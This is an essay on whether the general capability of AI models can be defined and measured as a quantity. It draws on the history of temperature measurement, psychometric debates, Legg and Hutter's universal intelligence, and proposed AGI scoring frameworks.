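People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists could define temperature independently of them. This history, which the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the best evidence against a strict reading of the premise that a property must be defined before it can be measured.

Temperature measurement began with the sensation of hot and cold and instruments that roughly followed it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each marked degrees by their own standard, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book. Makers needed fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature.

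Investigators had trouble using boiling water as a fixed point for thermometers, though it was an obvious candidate. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The Genevan scholar Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. The temperature of steam at standard pressure was steadier than that of the water, so investigators adopted it as the fixed point.

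Two fixed points do not settle the degrees between them. Take three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, that all read 0 in melting ice and 100 at the boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which is right, one would need the law

X = f(Y)

that gives the temperature X from the volume Y of the liquid. But to test that law, one would already have to know X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. AI evaluators have the same problem when they want to get from a score to an ability.

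De Luc tried to find out which thermometer was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water. On a scale where water boils at 80 degrees, equal parts of boiling and ice-cold water should give 40. In that mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc judged mercury the best. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption and argued that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, thought they were cooler.

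In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault set the theories aside and tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. According to NYU, when an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer in one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. A real property can have only one value in a given situation, so at least one of the mercury thermometers had to be wrong. Air thermometers passed the test that mercury thermometers failed, but this did not show that their readings were correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 °C.

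Other support came from methods that worked differently. In 1837 Claude Pouillet had measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which converts a temperature difference into an electric current. He got −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that, according to NYU. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance. He revised the definition after James Joule's work on energy, and the two did experiments that connected it with real gas thermometers.

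Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from the standards they have and use them to find and correct the faults in those standards. NYU illustrates it with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced. When two liquids are mixed, the vessel affects the temperature of the mixture, so it should start at the final temperature, which nobody knows yet. One can start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat. The error shrinks each time, even though the first guess was wrong.

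Regnault could not have defined temperature in Thomson's sense, but he could explain how to build and read an air thermometer. The metrologists' rule therefore holds in a modest form, also found in JCGM's wording, that the description must be detailed enough for the intended use. Under this reading, people can start measuring general capability without a final definition of it.

The research that made temperature precise also split the everyday idea of heat into several quantities, including specific heat and latent heat. Work on "capability" could likewise end with several quantities and no general one. Chang's account does seem to extend beyond physics. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that it also fits tests of people's sense of smell, which researchers use to study brain diseases.

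### What hardness and octane numbers buy

If work on capability never gets beyond the procedures, the argument's conclusion is correct, and a number published as general capability measures something narrower. That is less damaging than it sounds, because industry has long relied on such numbers.

To find the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into it with set forces and converts the depth of the dent into a number. An octane number describes how well a petrol resists knocking, a form of uncontrolled ignition, compared with blends of two reference fuels in a standard test engine. NIST's Chuck Ehrlich, who chaired the committee responsible for the VIM, gives both as examples of ordinal quantities in the presentation *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary*.

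A fixed procedure lets different laboratories get results that agree. Without sharing a theory of hardness, a steelworks and its customer can test the hardness of the same batch in two countries, expect the same number within a known tolerance, and write a minimum value into a contract. A government that buys AI models could use CAISI's combined score in the same way, if CAISI kept its procedure fixed for the length of the contract.

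When a property is defined only by the procedure that measures it, the result alone can't justify claims about anything beyond that procedure. Engineers, for example, had to watch gears wear out to learn whether harder steel makes them last longer. Different procedures also measure different quantities. The same petrol may score 95 on one of the two standard octane tests and 85 on the other, though neither test is faulty.

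The physicist Percy Bridgman, who founded operationalism, thought that length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses were strictly two concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he still allowed them to share a name as long as the results agreed within experimental error. This rule is reasonable for AI too. Two tests may share the name "general capability" if they give the same results for the same models, and otherwise each should be named after its procedure.

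Established fields also measure some properties before defining them. The "linewidth" of the tiny lines on a chip, like the diameter of a bore, can mean several things (*Titanic overconfidence*, 2026), and different instruments may measure different ones. When national institutes compare their results, they first try to agree on a definition, then correct each result to match it. AI evaluators could also agree on a definition, but they have no corrections to apply to their results.

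### The dispute over intelligence tests

Psychologists who use intelligence tests infer an ability from answers to a set of questions, much as evaluators of general-purpose AI do. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews the field that applies psychological testing to language models. The old dispute about whether these techniques measure anything also applies to their use on language models.

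Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, accused psychologists of assuming without any serious test that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, and then of overlooking that this was an assumption. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, explained what such a test would have to show. The levels of an attribute are ordered if, of any two different levels, one is greater, and the comparisons are consistent. The levels of a quantity must also add up, which order alone does not guarantee. For example, a three-metre plank is as long as a two-metre plank and a one-metre plank laid end to end.

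One can test for additivity even though abilities cannot be laid end to end. The mathematics, called conjoint measurement, deals with properties that one can only measure together. In a review, the statistician Shalizi gives the example of how smart a test-taker is and how hard the test is. The following success rates are invented.

| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 30% | 40% |
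| Model Y | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Model Z | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The order could not be clearer: Z beats Y and Y beats X on every set of tasks. Now assume that success depends only on the difference between a model's ability (x, y or z) and the difficulty of the tasks (h, m or e), and that a larger difference means more success. X does better on the medium tasks than Y does on the hard ones, and Y does better on the easy tasks than Z does on the medium ones. Therefore

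x − m > y − h

y − e > z − m

Adding the two lines and cancelling y and m gives

x − e > z − h

So X should do better on the easy tasks than Z does on the hard ones, but X gets 40% and Z gets 50%. No numbers for the abilities and difficulties fit the table, so saying how far Z is ahead of X on such a scale would be meaningless. This check, called double cancellation, is the simplest in a long series. In 2008 Michell knew of worked-out versions of only the first two checks.

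In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede that no result could refute classical test theory, because it defines a person's true score as the average over endless independent repetitions of the same test, which nobody can carry out. But they defend item response theory, the method behind CAISI's combined score, because its predictions can fail, and psychologists regularly reject such models when the data do not fit. Each check tests several assumptions at once: that the ability is a quantity, that it alone drives the answers, and that the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer has the right shape. In their view this is normal, because no science tests its hypotheses one at a time.

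This reply is based on a realist view of abilities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh treat the ability as a hypothetical cause that would explain the answers, much as other scientists postulate things they cannot see. Borsboom later made this a condition of validity. Under his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results.

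Michell was not persuaded by good fit, because test makers usually start with a large pool of questions and throw out the ones that fit badly. With enough effort, they can assemble questions that fit almost any statistical model. Michell also found it odd that data with less error would reveal less about the distances between AI models, whereas in other sciences better data allow more precise measurement. If every AI model that solves a task also solves all the easier ones, the results rank the models but don't show how far apart they are. Item response models calculate these distances from the exceptions, such as a strong AI model that fails an easy task, and treat the exceptions as random error.

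This applies to CAISI because its formula has the same form as the Rasch model, one of the models in dispute. If Michell is right, the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may partly reflect how irregular the results are. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not quietly drop the ones that fitted badly. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a joint test is still a test, but only if the testers keep such benchmarks in the analysis.

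Michell's objection concerns distances and not order, so people could still learn much of what they want to know if it holds. For example, CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 scored level with a model from December 2025 needs only a ranking. But even a ranking assumes that the tests reflect a single ability, which psychologists investigate with other tools, such as factor analysis.

Michell says researchers can also avoid the charge of pathology just by admitting what they assume. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this by presenting the existence of stable, latent attributes of AI systems as a hypothesis. It proposes to build and validate measurements with both conjoint-style axioms and statistics. Such an admission would not answer Uher's objection, in *Quantitative psychology under scrutiny* (2021), that psychological scores get their meaning from differences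 between people and not from a measurand. CAISI's scores similarly place models relative to one another.

### Where the comparisons break down

Developers can train a model to score higher on a benchmark without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Steelmakers can also aim for a high Rockwell number, but steel that reaches it does resist dents, and petrol blended for a high octane number does knock less in the test engine. Saxon and colleagues compare a scholar with an answer key, which also gets 100% on the exam but has none of the scholar's knowledge. Test questions leak into training data, and developers can overfit even to a hidden test set if it stays the same. Mari lists this "learn to test" effect among the open problems for chatbots.

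The effect undermines Regnault's method in particular. Agreement between two air thermometers is good evidence of a common cause, because nobody adjusted the air to make them agree. Two benchmarks may agree because of a general ability or because developers trained for both. New questions help for a while, although Saxon and colleagues expect even dynamic tests to become outdated.

The phenomena used to test thermometers were also stable. Ice melts at the same temperature as it did in Regnault's day, so later investigators could repeat the old experiments with better instruments. The uses of AI change, so a set of tasks that represented them well in 2024 may represent them badly now. Extending the scale is also harder for AI. Pouillet reached −40 °C with methods based on the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and an electric current, which were unlikely to share a fault. When models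 reach the top of a benchmark, evaluators usually add another, which may well have the same weaknesses.

A deeper difference is that an AI system's mathematical ability may not satisfy the principle that a property has a single value at a time. Temperature does, whether people measure it for cooking or for casting iron. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that software engineers may want a measure of mathematical ability that predicts accuracy in an application, while cognitive scientists want one that allows comparison with human thinking. Two careful tests could then disagree without either being faulty, and researchers could not use Regnault's criterion to choose between them.

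Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term Ballung concepts for ideas like this, which have fuzzy edges and a scope that depends on context. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include poverty and the quality of PhD programmes. A single number loses some of such a concept's meaning, so one needs a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) makes a similar distinction within Chang's approach between temperature, whose meaning can be standardised, and quality of life, whose meaning cannot. General capability seems closer to the quality of a PhD programme than to temperature, because its value depends on which uses matter to whom.

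Models are easier to measure than people in one respect. Classical test theory defines a true score as the average over endless independent repetitions of a test, which a person can't provide because people get tired and remember the questions. A tester with a fixed version of a model can ask it the same question a thousand times from the same starting state and estimate the true score by averaging the results. Stored copies of open-weight models could also serve as fixed reference points, since a laboratory can run the same copy in ten years and check whether it still has the same place in the ranking on a new test.

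### What only data can settle

Evaluators can establish by reasoning alone that a general score needs a stated procedure, and that without further evidence the score describes only the results of that procedure. They need empirical work to find out whether the further evidence exists, and several of the disputes above depend on experiments they could run.

Regnault's check can be applied to general-purpose AI fairly directly. Two teams would get the same written description of general capability, build their tests separately, and run them on the same thirty models. To limit the effect of training, the teams would write new questions after the developers had finished the models. If the two rankings differed by more than chance would explain, the description would be too vague to define even an ordinal quantity.

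Answering Michell's question would require tables like the one for models X, Y and Z, but with real success rates and enough trials to rule out chance. If the results repeatedly violated double cancellation, the ranking would still hold but the distances would be meaningless. Testing the objection from Saxon and colleagues would require another comparison. Evaluators would record a general score, wait for companies to put the models to work, and check whether the score had predicted the failures better than a narrow test would have.

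## Proposed definitions of general capability as a quantity

Unlike the early makers of thermometers, several AI researchers have started with definitions of general capability, or of intelligence, that do not depend on any existing benchmark. An institute could use such a definition only if the definition gave each model a single value and the staff could find that value.

### Reward in every computable environment

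The most ambitious proposal is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter presented in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. Chess, an exam or a job could be described in the same way if someone specified what earns a reward.

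The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action after any history. What goes on inside it does not matter.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
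- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In one simple environment, the agent can only move up or down, and in cycle k it earns a reward of 2^(−k) if its move differs from its previous one. An agent that always alternates earns every reward, while one that moves at random earns half the total on average.

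Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

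The formula gives sensible scores in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn something in almost any environment.

However, nobody can compute Υ. Finding K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they wanted a definition and left practical tests for later.

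Under these weights, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has 2^(−990) times the weight of one that takes 10 bits. A simulation of a hospital would surely take far more than 1,000 bits, so useful work such as drafting discharge letters contributes practically nothing to Υ. Legg and Hutter expected an agent with a high score to be flexible enough for many uses. That is plausible, but the definition does not guarantee it.

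### How the reference machine decides the ranking

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K(μ) depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, and agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game. On one machine, the shortest program for the maze takes 1 bit and the shortest for the card game takes 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A's total score is then 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, and its total score is 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.2125.

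| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Υ if the maze is simpler | Υ if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The ranking flips even though the agents behave identically in both cases. A scores higher whenever the maze has more than 1.2 times the weight of the card game. Making a program one bit shorter doubles the weight, so A scores higher if the maze's program is at least one bit shorter than the card game's, and B scores higher otherwise.

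The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight in Υ. Any such machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so the complexities measured on two machines never differ by more than the translator's length. Mathematicians often regard the choice as harmless for this reason, and a difference of 20 bits is negligible for a file of a billion bits. In Υ, the same difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

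Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's Υ can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ for the reference machine it is built on. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 under those weights, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

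One could exclude such contrived weights by insisting on a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of "natural". According to Leike and Hutter, the best-known attempt was to model machines that simulate one another at random, with a preference for short translators, and find each machine's long-run share, but no stable set of shares exists. One could also require a short translator to and from an agreed machine, but people would still have to agree on that machine.

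An institute could settle the matter by convention, as with hardness tests. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by choosing BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generated random BF programs and used each as an environment. The probability of generating a program halves with each extra bit of length, so the sampling already weights the environments, and the estimate of Υ is the average reward. They discarded programs that ran for too long, gave every trial a fixed length, and sampled 10,000 programs for most of the tests.

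In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did worse relative to the other agents in shorter trials, so the definition of the measurand should specify the trial length. The results held under small changes to BF, but Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine.

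They noted that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments made of lists. They thought that a complex machine, if one were wanted, should resemble the real world, so that each challenge came up as often as it does in reality. To build that machine, someone would need to know what the real challenges are and how often they occur, which amounts to knowing a task distribution.

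### Average success over a stated population of tasks

It is simpler to state the task distribution directly. A model's capability C is then

C = Σ w(t) × p(t)

where w(t) is the weight of task t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and p(t) is the model's chance of success at it under stated conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) contains a definition of this kind for single capabilities. It averages a model's score over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts. The model has the capability if the average stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording make little difference.

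Any institute that can draw tasks at random from the population can estimate C with a stated uncertainty. The difficulty is choosing the population. A company could sample last month's requests to its chatbot, which are at least real tasks. But those requests would depend on who the customers are, and people seldom ask for things they know the model can't do. Ten thousand requests for dinner recipes would also outweigh one question about a dangerous combination of drugs if every request counted equally, so someone would have to choose weights for importance and justify them.

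Even with a fixed set of tasks, evaluators must choose how to infer capability from the answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every evaluation assumes some theory of what it means to be capable. Most evaluators use the proportion of correct answers, as in classical test theory, which treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, the method behind CAISI's combined score, also accounts for the difficulty of each question.

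Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, needs both addition and subtraction. Suppose a model with both skills gets 10% of such sums wrong, and a model that lacks either skill guesses 20% of them correctly. A model that gets 90% right has probably mastered both skills. One that gets 20% right lacks at least one, but these sums alone can't show which. Some questions can be answered with any one of several skills, so the evaluator has to decide whether each question needs all its skills or only one.

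Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models on eight language tasks and analysed the same answers under four theories. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. However, item response theory gave one model a higher ability score for sorting words into categories than for spotting sarcasm, although it was equally accurate at both, because the sorting questions were harder. The two analyses based on skills differed more from each other. In one, only poor social reasoning could explain bad film recommendations. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, which explained part of the failure, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

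They also describe an error that repeating a question does not remove. A model's result on a question reflects its true score plus the effects of the wording, the settings and the context, plus random error. Repetition averages out only the random error. The effect of wording would average out only across many natural wordings, but benchmark writers usually write one per question, often in the same style. Evaluators can add rewordings, but must then decide which ones count as natural.

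Jo and Wilson do not recommend one theory over the others. They ask evaluators to fill in an Evaluation Card, which covers what a higher score should mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under a different theory. They acknowledge that some engineers want benchmarks only as rough tools for quick comparisons, and that others care only whether a score predicts results in practice. They reply that even rough tools involve assumptions, and that people later reuse the scores for larger claims. The card is in effect a form for specifying a measurand, but someone who fills it in for general capability still has to work out what a higher score should mean.

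Perrier's programme in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* is broader. It divides AI into layers, from the hardware up to the social setting in which people use a system, and matches methods to layers. Ordinary metrology suits the signals in a chip, while behaviour such as scheming calls for methods closer to psychological testing. At every layer, a scale has to reflect a real relation among the things on it. For capability, this means finding a function f such that

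f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when model a is at least as capable as model b

Such a function exists only if the comparisons are consistent. Suppose that "more capable" means "better at most tasks", and that three models rank in these orders:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | X | Y | Z |
| Code | Y | Z | X |
| Chemistry | Z | X | Y |

If "more capable" means better at most tasks, three systems can form a cycle in which X beats Y at two tasks out of three, Y beats Z at two, and Z beats X at two. No set of numbers can represent that cycle, so this definition cannot even rank the systems. Perrier sets out conditions that a definition of general capability must meet, but does not offer one that an institute could apply.

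### What a model would do if it tried

A definition of capability has to cover what a model can do, not only what it did. A pianist who is asleep still has the ability to play the piano. Similarly, a model that answers a chess question badly may lack the ability to answer it well, or it may have processed the question as the start of a comic story. The definition has to distinguish these cases.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on older work about human abilities. On their account, a model has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the quotation marks are theirs). They also work out a version of this condition that testers can apply to language models.

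On this account, capability is what a model would do if it tried, so if a suitable prompt raises the model's score, the higher score is better evidence of its capability. This is a reason to adapt the prompt to the model, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 in mathematics. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which need more training.

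The definition leaves open how often a model must succeed to count as reliable and how long testers should look for a good prompt. If a hundred prompts fail, the next one may still work. Testers can therefore show more easily that a model has a capability than that it lacks it.

Even for a single task, "can" may refer to several quantities. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines three, which differ in what the tester does about the task's prerequisites. To add up the values in a bar chart, for instance, a model first has to read the bars. Suppose it gets the total right 60% of the time on its own (natural capability), 90% when the tester supplies the correct readings (intrinsic capability) and 30% when the tester supplies wrong ones (resilience capability). This model can add but often misreads charts, and wrong information easily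 misleads it. An institute could measure all three quantities if it had identified the prerequisites correctly.

Harding and Sharadin's condition requires a specific task, so it can be applied to "can draft a discharge letter" but not to "is generally capable." One could count the tasks that a model can do, but that would still require a list of tasks and a weight for each.

### From a contested idea to a score

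Social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that evaluators of AI have the same kind of problem and should use similar methods. They distinguish four levels:

1. The background concept is everything that people understand by a term.
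2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things one can observe.
3. The instruments include questions, guidelines for annotators and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the results of applying the instruments.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematise it, researchers choose particular groups and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They also decide how to combine the counts, in this case by adding them. They recruit annotators, write guidelines and collect text only after making these choices.

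People who can't check a benchmark's code can still debate the definition of what it measures. Wallach and colleagues found in their own work that members of the groups concerned may object to patterns a definition leaves out, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". For general capability, doctors, teachers and insurers could debate which tasks matter before anyone writes a test.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument. For example, MATH and FrontierMath are both used as evidence of "mathematical reasoning", but MATH was designed with problem solving in mind and FrontierMath with contributions to mathematical research. Descriptions of such benchmarks rarely include a full definition of mathematical reasoning. Some mathematics scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's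 training data, although that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. For a score of general capability, they might lead to the following checks.

| Kind of validity | A check on a score of general capability |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the test look reasonable to people who know the subject? |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the idea, and does the test follow the definition? |
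| Convergent | Do other sound tests of general capability give similar results? |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other things, such as the length of the answers? |
| Hypothesis | Does the score confirm what people already know, for example that a model beats its much weaker predecessor? |
| Predictive | Does the score predict results outside the test, such as failures at work? |
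| Consequential | What happens to people if governments or companies act on the score? |

An institute could follow this procedure with methods it already has. But Wallach and colleagues stress that evidence of validity in one context may not carry over to another, so users must check again in each new one. That is manageable for a fingerprint matcher, but people constantly put general-purpose models to new uses, so the checking would never end. The procedure also does not determine which definition to adopt. Two institutes could follow it carefully and end up with different measurands, each well documented.

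### Ten human abilities at 10% each

Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on adapted versions of such tests. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests and which underlies most major intelligence tests.

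Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
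| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sound and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without made-up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
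| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for workarounds, such as putting a whole project into the prompt because the model can't remember it from one day to the next. They argue that this is expensive and fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The measurand is a property of the model alone. A customer might reasonably disagree with that choice and care only whether the whole system, including the model's notes and search tools, gets the job done.

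The definition fixes the abilities, their weights and the kinds of task, but not the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues left the questions open because a model can pass a fixed dataset without having mastered the task. They acknowledge that different graders can therefore arrive at different totals. An institute would have to settle the questions, the pass marks and the model's settings before it could expect two laboratories to agree. The settings matter because GPT-5, for example, often takes a long time when it reasons at length, so the same setting may help with reasoning and hurt the score for speed.

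Some of the weights within the ten abilities are hard to defend. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as one of many reasonable choices. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could reach 90% while scoring zero for long-term memory storage, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

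That warning has not satisfied critics. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework an improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% for speed gets nine points towards AGI even if it cannot retain anything. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses, and replaces the plain average of the ability scores s₁ to s₁₀ with a family of averages:

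M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak abilities more weight. Fourati averages M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the total Fourati worked with, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The lower figures also depend on an arbitrary choice. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, but using one thousandth would give it about 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the 24% is a percentage of an ideal profile, while the ARC-AGI-2 results are percentages of a set of puzzles.

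The choice of abilities is as contestable as the weights. A standard version of the CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to a single sensory and motor domain. A system without a body could in principle score 100% on the Hendrycks scale and only 50% on the LAPITHS scale. The LAPITHS score also averages marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 that the paper describes as ordinal, although ordinal quantities cannot be averaged under the VIM's definition.

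Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection to using human tests on machines in 2007. A computer could do well on an intelligence test by using special-purpose methods for answering test questions, and be nearly useless at everything else. Nobody suspects this of a person who does well. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by specifying tasks instead of fixed questions, and by advising evaluators to reword the questions. Whether abilities that correlate in people also correlate in AI models is an empirical question.

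### Definitions that do not coincide

Legg and Hutter defended an uncomputable definition by comparing it with randomness. An infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians use imperfect tests, even though the definition is clear. Mathematicians can also define a random sequence as one that no program can significantly compress, and the two definitions pick out the same sequences. This agreement is good evidence that both capture what people meant by "random".

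The definitions of general capability show no such agreement. History makes up 2% of the AGI score and practically none of universal intelligence, while its weight in a sample of chatbot requests depends on how many users want help with homework. Any of these definitions could specify a measurand once someone fixed the remaining details, and that quantity could be called general capability. But it may not be what people want to know when they ask how capable a model is. Mari justified a definition of a bore's diameter by the fact that it predicts whether a piston will pass through. No definition of general capability has a comparable guarantee, and only results from outside the test can show whether the measured value predicts how well a model will do the work people have in mind.

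## Whether scores on many tests point to one quantity

Victor Regnault compared thermometers with one another before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. Similarly, some researchers now compare the scores of many language models on many benchmarks to see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. If so, one number per model may account for most of the scores, even though nobody has defined what that number measures.

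In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. AI researchers have borrowed the statistical methods that grew out of this work.

### How factor analysis works

The correlation between two tests is 1 if their scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Factor analysis tries to reproduce the correlations among many tests from a few unobserved variables, called factors. With a single factor g, a model's score on test j is

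xⱼ = λⱼ g + eⱼ

once the analyst has rescaled g and each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading λⱼ describes how strongly the test depends on the factor, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test, including chance. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

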